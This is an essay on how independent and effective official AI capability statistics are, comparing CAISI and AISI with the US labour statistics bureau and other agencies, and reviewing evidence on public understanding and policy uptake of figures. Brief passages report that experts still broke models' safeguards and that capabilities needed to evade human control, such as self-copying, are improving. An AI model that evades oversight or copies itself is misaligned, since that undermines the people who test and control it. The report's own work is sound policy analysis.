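According to two anonymous former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), by November CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) is the same article, so it adds no evidence. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.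 The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI, but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned.

Outsiders have also had trouble seeing the rules for testing. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the AI testing framework, alleging that secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

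### What legal protection achieved elsewhere

CAISI has no law defining its job, which makes it easy to sideline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has had such a law since the nineteenth century, but Trump still dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, on 1 August 2025. That morning the Bureau had reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July and had cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump claimed, without evidence, that the figures were rigged.

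The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8 for a four-year term. The term gave her little protection, because by law a commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed".

The Bureau revises its monthly job estimates because some employers answer the survey late. It publishes the revisions, as good practice requires, but Trump treated them as proof of manipulation. A public body for AI would face the same risk. A hostile minister could easily have presented the change in AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber capabilities as evidence of incompetence or a plot.

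The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept publishing unwelcome figures after Trump dismissed its commissioner. In September 2025, under an acting head, it reported that the economy had lost jobs in June, a worse result than the one that had angered him. Career staff, not the commissioner, calculate the estimates using published methods, and outsiders can compare the results with private payroll data and unemployment claims. Falsifying the series would therefore take much more than one dismissal, though the dismissal may still frighten the next commissioner or make people doubt the numbers.

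The Cyber Safety Review Board had much less to protect it. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents, which makes it the closest American precedent for a body that investigates AI incidents. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The department said it wanted to stop misusing resources and put national security first. The dismissals left unfinished the board's investigation of Chinese hackers' intrusion into American phone companies.

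Separate funding has limits too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator, gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't use the yearly budget to cut its funding. In February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to ask the Federal Reserve for the next instalment.

| Body | Legal basis | Protection for its leaders | Funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
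| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Law | Four-year term, but the president can end it | Yearly budget | Commissioner dismissed; figures continued |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | None | Department's budget | All members dismissed; investigation unfinished |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Law | President can dismiss the director | Federal Reserve | Acting director declined the next instalment |
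| CAISI | No law of its own | None | Yearly budget and a loan | Director removed; reports reportedly halted, then partly resumed |

These are only four cases, all under one president, and only one of the bodies publishes official statistics as its main job. Still, they suggest that a fixed term gives little protection if the president can end it at will. Congress can't easily fix that, because a 2020 Supreme Court ruling limited its power to protect the single head of an executive agency from dismissal.

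A routine that many people run and outsiders can check seems to protect the numbers better. For AI, that would mean publishing the methods and the release calendar before the first figures. A legal duty to publish on a fixed date would also help, although governments can fail to meet such duties, as the European Commission apparently did with its list of high-risk models.

Splitting the work between a statistics office and a safety institute would also make interference harder, because a minister would have to pressure both. In the United States, however, both might report to the same president.

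### Depending on the companies

A public body can also lose its independence to the companies it measures. Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to hand over a model before release. The American executive order asks companies to submit advanced models up to 30 days before their planned release to other partners, but companies can refuse.

Without developers' cooperation, CAISI could still test released models as an ordinary customer, but it would lose early access and access to versions with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. It used such versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to measure capability for the GLM-5.2 report. The public versions refuse many cyber requests, which would make the models look less capable than they are. CAISI didn't need permission to test the Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights and CAISI ran them on its own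 servers.

If American developers withdrew, CAISI's comparison between the two countries would therefore understate American capabilities. On one of CAISI's cyber benchmarks, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the problems and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%. If CAISI could test only the public version of GPT-5.5, and that version's safeguards blocked half of the attempts that would have succeeded, its score would fall to about 35% and GLM-5.2 would appear to be ahead.

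A company could benefit from this without withdrawing. Testers who know they could lose access over harsh results may soften their wording or choose easier questions without being asked. This kind of pressure leaves no trace, and there is no public evidence that it has affected AISI or CAISI. AISI has published unwelcome findings about developers' safeguards, but it didn't name the developers or their models, which made publication much less damaging to the companies.

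A statistics office could at least name in each release the developers that had declined to take part, and show a gap instead of estimating their scores. Legal powers would go further. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can in some circumstances demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses.

Public testers also depend on AI companies for staff. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Testing frontier models well would be hard without people like him, since few others know how developers build them. But former employees may have friends or shares at a company they now test, and they may hope to return. Rules on shareholdings, and on testing a former employer's models, would reduce these conflicts. Burns's removal suggests a different risk, that politicians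 at odds with a company may distrust anyone who has worked there.

Contractors bring similar problems. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best were about 67% accurate. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This gave the public some results from CAISI's work while CAISI itself was publishing little. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A statistics office would need strict rules before it let a company partly owned by a model developer write the test and publish the scores.

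Some developers want a stronger CAISI. In June, OpenAI asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and told the administration that preserving CAISI's power was important. OpenAI may value competent testing, but it may also prefer dealing with a civilian centre it knows well rather than with security officials who could delay its releases.

### The budgets and positions of AISI and CAISI

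CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's because it also counts half of a $10 million government loan that CAISI is spreading over two years. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

The difference affects what each body can find. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported problems in private, but the public evidence suggests that the United States, whose companies make most of the leading models, relies heavily on a foreign government to test them.

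AISI also has more influence in its own government than CAISI has in the American one. CAISI played only a small part in the American decisions to restrict models in 2026. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. An interim director appointed in September 2025 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

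These links help AISI's findings reach people who can act on them, but they don't make AISI independent. It has no law of its own either, and its funding comes through a minister's department. Leung can legitimately hold both jobs in a research body that advises the government, but in a statistics office the same person shouldn't advise the prime minister on AI policy and also decide when to publish figures that might embarrass him. If AISI's results became official statistics, someone without a policy role would need to control their release.

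American lawmakers have proposed making CAISI's position more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

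More money would pay for better tests, and a law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but neither would stop a future administration from replacing the director or delaying a report. To protect the figures, Congress would also have to specify who decides what goes into each release and require CAISI to publish on fixed dates.

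## Whether the numbers reach people outside the field

A figure can be accurate and free from political interference but still be almost unknown outside the field. People have to see, understand, trust and remember a figure before it can change their minds directly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) described its Trends Report as an accessible summary designed to "cut through hype and misinformation", so it was aiming well beyond specialists. Journalists' and politicians' use of AISI's figures gives some idea of how far they spread. Surveys and experiments on prices, jobs and COVID-19 show more about how people take in published statistics, although people may respond differently to figures about AI.

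### What journalists made of AISI's report

The trade body techUK gave technology companies a fairly careful summary of the report on the day AISI published it (*UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). techUK explained that AISI had combined results from over 30 models to illustrate broad trends.

Other writers drew opposite lessons from the report. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, written for readers who manage business risk, led with the improvement in safeguards but kept the warning that every system was still vulnerable. Werner (2025), in *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, said that safeguards were lagging behind capabilities. The report partly supports both accounts. Experts needed far longer to break a newer model's safeguards than an older one's, but they succeeded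 both times. There is no obvious way to compare that extra time with the growth in what models can do, so each writer had to decide which mattered more.

AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* left out task length, writing that "the performance of these systems is doubling in some critical areas every eight months". Many readers would take performance to mean a success rate, but a success rate of 50% can double only once. The article also says that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 10% to 50% within a single year. AISI's starting figure dates from late 2023, so the rise probably took longer.

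The headline about models beating PhD experts left out that the comparison was on answering test questions. The UK government's announcement included a suitable caveat that was short enough for any article, but put it near the end: "These are controlled tests, not real-world use". AISI could make such a caveat harder to drop by putting it in the same sentence as the figure.

A few articles can't show how many people AISI reached. Download figures would help a little, though many people download reports they never read. AISI would learn more by asking a random sample of the public what they had heard about AI's abilities and checking whether they understood it.

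### What reached Parliament

In a briefing for peers, the House of Lords Library quoted a sentence from the Trends Report saying that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". That sentence gives the direction of the change but not its size, although AISI also had figures showing a steep rise in one of these capabilities, self-copying. The Library also quoted the International AI Safety Report, which described "rudimentary versions" of some abilities to undermine oversight.

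Ministers have used other kinds of numbers. A month before the Trends Report, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In June 2026, a month after AISI published its estimate of faster cyber progress, peers asked about AI and national security. The minister's opening answer, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentioned AISI's early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but the figures it gave were for £1.6 billion of government investment.

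In a January debate on AI risks, Lord Colgrain said that only the United States and China were ahead of Britain in AI investment (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Lord Leong, began the substantive part of his reply with recent remarks by the head of MI5 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

AISI's name and workload seem to reach people outside the field more easily than its findings do. A peer can quote a sum of money or a count of models without explanation, but would need half a minute to explain a time horizon. This is based on a few exchanges rather than a count of every mention, and officials may well give ministers capability figures in private.

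Opinion polls are also easy to quote. In December 2025 the MP Anneliese Dodds cited research in which 72% of people said they would feel more comfortable with AI if it was properly regulated, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). This shows what people want from government, but people can want regulation without knowing what the latest models can do. To measure knowledge, a pollster would have to ask questions with right answers, such as whether any AI model has completed a simulated attack on a company network.

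### METR's chart and its caveats

METR's time-horizon chart has reached general commentary. The American journalist Derek Thompson called it famous and wrote an essay to correct several major misunderstandings about it. He quoted Sydney Von Arx of METR as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph". The chart is free to view, but only paying subscribers can read all of Thompson's corrections.

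Specialists can be too trusting as well. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that even experts accepted the chart because it made a story they already believed appear rigorous. It mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people. It accepts that METR had been open about the first problem, but evidently not everyone who sees the chart learns of the caveat in the original paper.

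Some caveats are too technical to reach people outside the field. A business that wants to leave a model unsupervised might ask for its time horizon at 99% reliability. METR (2026) explained that measuring this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero. METR also warned against reading too much into horizons of months or years, partly because its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve working with other people.

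No newspaper will print all of these caveats next to a chart. A publisher could choose the one or two that correct the most common mistakes, but it would first have to find out what those mistakes are.

### How many people notice official statistics

Established statistics have had decades to become familiar. NatCen's *Public Confidence in Official Statistics* reports a late-2023 survey of 2,364 adults in Britain, in which 74% had heard of the ONS and 93% had heard of the Bank of England. A third of those who had heard of the ONS knew only its name, so about half of all respondents knew it at least somewhat. The UK Statistics Authority oversees official statistics, but its announcement of the results, *Public confidence in official statistics*, did not separate out those who knew only the name and said that 74% knew the ONS well or somewhat.

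Far fewer people, 35%, had ever used or referred to ONS statistics, and only 4% did so frequently. Among people with a degree, 55% had used them, compared with 13% of people with no qualifications. But 60% saw statistics of some kind in the news at least several times a week, so journalists reach many people who would never visit the ONS website. On social media, 41% of people aged 18 to 24 saw statistics every day, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over.

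These figures are probably somewhat too high. Only about 21% of households responded, and people who agree to answer questions about statistics are likely to be more interested in them than people who don't. Respondents' memories are also unreliable, since more of them recalled taking part in the ONS's coronavirus survey than is plausible given the size of its sample.

A smaller agency can expect less recognition. Northern Ireland's statistics agency, NISRA, found in 2024 that 42% of people had heard of it. According to Global News' *25% of Canadians say StatCan not free of political influence*, 65.5% of people in a Canadian government poll had never heard of the Labour Force Survey, which produces the monthly unemployment rate. Some of them may still have known the rate without knowing which survey it came from.

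AISI is younger and smaller than any of these agencies, so most of the public probably won't know it well. Its numbers could still reach the public if broadcasters reported them on a regular date, as they do with inflation, but newsrooms can't plan for a report that comes out irregularly.

### What people understand

In *Falling inflation, tight labour market, and recessions*, Runge, da Silva Gomes and Hughes describe an August 2022 survey in which YouGov tested how well people in Britain understood common economic terms. YouGov asked what it meant if the inflation rate had fallen from 10.1% to 6.1%. Half knew that prices were still rising, but more slowly, while 36% thought prices had fallen.

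| Term or headline | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| A fall in the inflation rate | 50% |
| Recession | 53% |
| GDP | 44% |
| Tight labour market | 36% |
| Economic inactivity | 22% |

People did much better on matters that affected their own money. More than three-quarters correctly answered questions about how interest rates affect savers and borrowers, and 85% knew that inflation had risen. An earlier study, *Public Understanding of Economics and Economic Statistics* (Hudson-Sharp), had likewise found, from a survey of 1,665 people and focus groups with another 130, that participants made sense of the economy through their own finances.

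The answers to the inflation question suggest that people could also misread a doubling time. When AISI revised its estimate for cyber tasks, an accurate headline could have said that the doubling time had fallen, which means that growth has sped up. If a third of people think that a lower inflation rate means lower prices, a fair number could think that a lower doubling time means slower AI progress.

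da Silva Gomes (2023), in *Public Understanding of Economics and Economic Statistics After the COVID-19 Pandemic*, suggests replacing "a fall in the inflation rate" with "prices are still going up, just not as quickly". AISI could similarly say that the tasks models can complete are getting longer, and faster than before. This is less precise, but readers can go on to the number once they know which way it points.

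Misunderstanding can also damage trust. Someone who reads that prices have fallen and then pays more at the supermarket may conclude that the statisticians are lying. An office worker who reads that AI has surpassed PhD experts and then watches a chatbot fail at a simple spreadsheet might come to a similar conclusion about AISI.

### What households and managers know about inflation

Surveys about inflation come closest to testing whether people remember a published figure. In 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, sponsored a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 31 countries. *A global survey of household perceptions and expectations* (2025) reports that most people recognised their central bank's name, but only about half knew that keeping prices stable was one of its goals. In advanced economies, households expected about twice as much inflation as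 professional forecasters did. They also thought wages had lost 6% of their buying power since the pandemic, although wages had broadly kept up with prices in the official data.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar problem. In its own survey, more than 90% of people had heard of the ECB, but only 43% said they knew it was responsible for price stability (Schnabel, 2025, *Financial literacy and monetary policy transmission*).

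In February, the Bank of England (2026) asked people in Britain whether interest rates on things like mortgages and savings had gone up or down over the past year, and 32% said up while 35% said down. Some people's own loans may have moved against the general trend, but many respondents must have been wrong about the direction of one of the most heavily reported numbers in the economy.

*The Inflation Expectations of U.S. Firms* (Candia, Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2024) found that American managers, too, were largely uninformed about recent inflation and monetary policy. It used a quarterly survey of 300 to 600 firms that began in 2018. When asked in the survey for the Federal Reserve's inflation target, which is 2%, about 65% of respondents didn't know or wouldn't answer, according to NBER's *Firms’ Inflation Expectations Show Little Evidence of Anchoring* (2021). Fewer than 20% gave a number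 between 1.5% and 2.5%. Many also misjudged the previous year's inflation by more than a percentage point, although anyone could look it up for free.

These managers may have been behaving sensibly, since inflation had been low and steady for years and they lost little by ignoring it. In the international survey, people in emerging economies were more likely to recognise their central bank than people in rich ones, possibly because inflation there is less stable. By the same logic, a bank's head of security might follow AISI's cyber figures closely while its head of marketing ignores them.

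Surveys like these rarely show why people don't know a figure. A manager who can't give the inflation target may never have seen it, or may have seen it ten times and forgotten it. The ECB could examine this more closely after it announced a new inflation target in July 2021. According to ECB slides, only a few households had taken in any news about the bank two months later, and some of those got it wrong.

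Ehrmann and Georgarakos then gave different explanations of the new target to randomly chosen groups of consumers. An explanation of how the bank's policy stabilises the economy did most to make the target credible. It also worked on people with little financial knowledge, and its effect lasted longer. Adding topics that people might relate to, such as climate risks and housing costs, made no further difference. This suggests that AISI should briefly explain why a figure matters rather than link it to existing public worries, though a central bank's target is quite different from a test score.

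### Whom people trust

NatCen found that 87% of people with an opinion trusted the ONS, compared with 31% who trusted the government and 25% who trusted the media. The most common reason for trusting ONS statistics was that the ONS had no vested interest in the results. Among people who distrusted the statistics, the most common complaint was that politicians misrepresented them. The rules on early access and political comment are therefore aimed at a real public concern.

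Some of this trust is fairly shallow, since 72% of people who had never heard of the ONS said they trusted it. They were probably expressing a general confidence in anything called an office for national statistics, because they can't have been judging its record. AISI can't count on the same goodwill, because it is part of a government department. People might trust its figures as much as they trust the ONS or only as much as they trust ministers, a difference of 56 percentage points.

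Trust also varies between statistics from the same office. In the NatCen survey, 76% thought the census was free from political interference, but 53% thought the same of crime figures. An AI incident count is probably more like crime figures, because it depends on what people report, and ministers may take the blame when it rises.

Public trust can lag behind events. NatCen asked its questions just as the problems with the ONS's labour force survey were becoming public. In September 2026, MPs criticised the toxic culture that had existed at the top of the ONS around that time, according to UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026). The National Statistician and the chair of the UK Statistics Authority's board had both stepped down during the MPs' inquiry.

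Experts followed the quality of each series more closely. In the CfM-NIESR survey *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics*, about three-fifths of 18 economists had high confidence in the ONS's consumer price figures, while about half had low or very low confidence in its labour market figures. For a new AI series, approval from people who can check the method would be better evidence of quality than a high score in a general poll.

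### Stating uncertainty

Officials sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust a figure less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested this on 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. One randomly chosen group also saw a range of 10% to 34%. Another also read that there was some uncertainty and that the percentage "could be somewhat higher or lower".

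Although the top of the range was more than three times the bottom, the range made people trust the number only slightly less and did not affect their trust in its producers. The vague sentence reduced trust in both. Kerr and colleagues found much the same in a second experiment with 2,309 people in Britain. That experiment included projections of deaths, which makes the result more useful for AI, where readers care mainly about the future.

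Other studies have had mixed results. Kerr and colleagues mention one in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* cites research in which people's existing beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected how they interpreted a range. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is overhyped may remember only the lower end.

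A different experiment that Kerr and colleagues describe may matter more for a field where estimates change as fast as AISI's did. Telling readers that a GDP estimate was likely to be revised did not affect their trust in its source. AISI could probably have attached the same warning to its eight-month figure with little loss of trust, and the change to 4.7 months would then have looked less like a mistake.

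### Charts of exponential growth

People tend to underestimate exponential growth because they imagine it continuing in a straight line, according to *Is my visualization better than yours?* A chart can reduce or worsen this error, depending on its scale. If a model's time horizon grows from 15 minutes to 16 hours in six doublings, the last doubling takes up half the height of a chart with an ordinary (linear) scale, and the first is almost invisible. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling takes up the same height, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

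Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 Americans a chart of COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale and asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. Their regression results imply that about 84% of people with the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic one. For an imaginary disease, where nobody could rely on the news, the figures were 92% and 10%. People with the linear chart also made better predictions for the following week.

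The test somewhat favoured the linear chart, because it asked about the number of deaths and a logarithmic chart is designed to show rates of growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that a logarithmic scale helped people predict exponential growth, at least at rates of around 31%. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found that the choice of scale did not affect people's support for confinement.

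An office could sensibly lead with a linear chart for the public and offer a logarithmic one to people who want to check whether growth is speeding up. The linear chart makes every AI model before the last few look useless, but a short table of past time horizons, in minutes and hours, would fix that.

### A clearer doubling time

Hyperight's sentence about performance doubling every eight months shows how a correct estimate can turn into a misleading one. When AISI published its faster estimate in May, it could have tried to prevent this with a version for general readers:

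> AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading AI model, would succeed four times in five at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. If progress continues at the recent pace, models a year later will succeed as often at tasks that take an expert about an hour and a half (range 1 hour 25 minutes to 2 hours). The estimates come from controlled tests, not attacks on real companies, and AISI will revise them as it tests new models.

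The hour and a half is 16 minutes multiplied by 5.9, the yearly growth factor at AISI's newer doubling time. The range reflects how much AISI's estimate changed when AISI left out one model at a time. It covers only that source of error, so a real release should give a wider range.

This version also makes the revision easier to follow. At the old doubling time of eight months, the same 16 minutes would have grown to only about 45 minutes in a year. Readers are much less likely to misread "an hour and a half instead of 45 minutes" than "the doubling time has fallen from eight months to 4.7 months".

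This version is several times longer than Hyperight's sentence, though, so an editor would probably cut everything after the second sentence, including the caveat about controlled tests. It may also lead readers to mistake a measurement of the past for a forecast, and newer models had already beaten the trend by the time AISI published it. Before a release, AISI could ask people what each of a few versions means, as the inflation survey did, and use the one that the fewest people get wrong.

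## Whether the numbers change decisions

People can notice a figure, understand it and trust it without doing anything differently. Hardly anyone has tested whether AI statistics change decisions, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as tax collection, pollution and inflation.

### Leaders who learn what works

Some of the best evidence on whether numbers change political leaders' decisions comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 1,818 mayors into two groups and invited one to a 45-minute session at a convention. A local instructor explained how much reminder letters had increased tax payments in earlier trials. She showed the mayors a template, and they left with a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used such reminders.

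Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they may have been keener on raising taxes than the rest. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared everyone in the invited group with everyone in the other group, then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who didn't attend. They estimated that attending raised the chance of using reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32%. The invitation alone raised it by about 3.9 points (10.3 × 0.379).

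The 10.3-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3, so its 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The session probably worked, but its true effect could be much smaller than the estimate. Hjort and colleagues also couldn't rule out that a plain recommendation, with no evidence behind it, would have worked just as well, in which case the numbers added nothing.

Governments often don't act even on results from their own trials. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to official letters and emails. City staff helped design the messages and received the results in a short, non-technical report. The cities later used a tested message from 27% of the trials.

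| Kind of trial | Share of trials whose message the city adopted |
|---|---|
| The message did worse than the alternative | 25% |
| It did better, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
| It did better by a statistically significant amount | 30% |
| The city already sent a similar message | 67% |
| The city had sent nothing similar before | 12% |

The strength of the evidence hardly affected whether cities acted on the results. Cities were far more likely to act if they already had a routine for sending the message, because staff then only had to change the wording. Academics and behavioural specialists had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. Forgetting doesn't seem to have been the problem, since 14 of the 15 city contacts who said they remembered the results recalled them correctly. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked what would help, city staff rated priority from their leaders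 above money and training, and rated stronger evidence and reminders lowest.

A capability series might therefore most influence decisions that officials already make regularly, such as setting AISI's budget or reviewing a compute threshold. It would be much less likely to make them set up something new. But both studies dealt with cheap, uncontroversial letters. Restricting an AI model can cost a company a lot of money, so evidence alone will probably have even less effect on decisions to restrict one.

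### How officials read a new number

A figure can change a person's mind, and so their decision, only if they give it some weight. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The officials then saw the result of one study and guessed again. On average they moved their guesses about 31% of the way towards the study's result, though about a quarter didn't change theirs at all.

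How far someone should move depends on how precise the new estimate is compared with what they already know. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, used the standard formula as a benchmark:

new belief = old belief + k × (new estimate − old belief)

k = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

V₁ is the variance (the square of the standard error) of the old belief, and V₂ is the variance of the new estimate. Suppose an official thinks the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, with a standard error of two months, then reads a new estimate of 4.7 months. If the new estimate has a standard error of one month, k is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the official should revise the doubling time to about 5.4 months. If its standard error is two months, k is 0.5 and the revised figure should be about 6.4 months.

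Vivalt and Coville tested 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, about a fifth of them policymakers. Respondents gave too little weight to the precision of results and changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. Together, the two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% too large, with a margin of error 31% too narrow. The policymakers were no more biased than the researchers, but they started out more confident despite knowing less about the programmes.

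Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news among Brazilian officials, so it may not be universal. With AI, people won't agree on which news is good. For example, a minister for industry might welcome a shorter doubling time that alarms the minister for security.

In both experiments, officials underreacted to precision. In Brazil, one study of a children's programme was about 38 times as large as another, so officials should have given its result about 38 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs. They gave it only 5.4 times as much. Vivalt and Coville found that people respond better to sample sizes than to equivalent confidence intervals. AISI could therefore give a range and also state prominently how many tasks and models the estimate is based on.

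Officials also care where evidence comes from. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between imaginary programmes. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the evaluation came from their own country. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials also preferred studies from places like their own. Brazilian mayors, however, gave American studies as much weight as those from developing countries. A government might therefore take its own statistics office more seriously than a foreign one, even when both have tested the same model.

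### Evidence in a divided Congress

Legislators have an extra reason to ignore a figure if it may help the other side. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang matched documents from congressional committees and think tanks to the scientific papers they cited. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones.

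The two parties also used different papers. Among papers cited at least twice in congressional documents, both sides used 31.1%, compared with the 58.7% expected if party made no difference. Differences in subject don't fully explain this gap. Two think tanks, one on each side, cited 62 papers between them in documents about the minimum wage, but only one paper appeared in both. The left-leaning think tank cited research on who gains and who loses, while nearly all the research the other cited was about jobs.

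*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that the papers both sides cited clustered in subjects such as monetary policy and health care. The overlap in citations was about half the level expected by chance in economics, but only 20–25% in computer science. Papers cited by both sides also tended to be older, which is a problem for AI, where a capability test can stop being useful within a year.

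These studies don't establish that official statistics explain the greater overlap in economics, because they counted research papers rather than statistics and can't show what caused the overlap. A citation also doesn't prove influence, since a committee may decide first and look for supporting evidence afterwards.

The same material can also affect legislators differently depending on their party. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested this with state legislators, using material about harmful childhood experiences. They measured whether legislators engaged with the material, not how they voted.

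### What a briefing has that a table lacks

The session in Brazil gave mayors several things that a quarterly table of AI figures would not:

- **Something specific to do.** The mayors could copy the template and send it out. A table that shows 14 incidents doesn't tell a minister what to do about them.
- **A person to ask.** The session included 15 minutes for questions.
- **Good timing.** The mayors were about to start four-year terms.
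- **Power to act.** A mayor can order a tax letter, but one member of Congress can't pass a law.

Regular contact with researchers may help too. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a pilot that paired researchers with ten congressional offices. The offices could ask for evidence as they needed it, and they made 79 requests about children and young people. A later randomised trial in Congress reported an effect on the use of research in legislation.

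A neutral statistics office can't draft laws for ministers, but AISI or a parliamentary library could brief legislators on the policy options. They could do this on the morning of a release, once the figures are public. This would keep advice separate from measurement, as the rules for official statistics require.

A government can also tie a decision to a figure in advance, as with the proposed thresholds for automated AI research. American Social Security payments rise automatically with consumer prices, so the price index affects government spending without anyone having to argue for a change. A law could similarly require a review of safeguards whenever the rate of serious incidents doubled. The figure would then influence policy, but companies would have a much stronger reason to keep incidents out of it.

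### When disclosure changes companies

Public figures can also put pressure on companies directly. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that this works only when a whole chain of events takes place. People have to find the information useful when they make a choice, and then choose differently. The company has to notice, and then respond by fixing the problem. Restaurant hygiene grades suit this chain much better than a national count of AI incidents would:

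| What has to happen | Hygiene grade | Anonymous AI incident count |
|---|---|---|
| People see it when they choose | The card is in the window | A buyer may never come across it |
| They can choose differently | They can eat next door | The count doesn't show which developer is safer |
| The company notices | It loses customers | No particular developer loses customers |
| The company fixes the problem | It cleans the kitchen | It has little reason to respond |

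Fung, Graham and Weil treat America's colour-coded terrorism alerts as a failure. The government told people that the risk had gone up but rarely told them what to do about it. An official AI risk level without any advice would have the same defect.

Pollution figures have had more effect. Since the late 1980s, the US Toxics Release Inventory has made factories report how much of certain chemicals they release. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen showed in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

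Those cuts are less certain than they look, because the companies calculated their own emissions. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton later compared the reports with air monitor readings and found that the readings didn't always reflect the large reductions companies reported. An AI incident count would also rely on companies' own reports, and there is no equivalent of an air monitor to check them.

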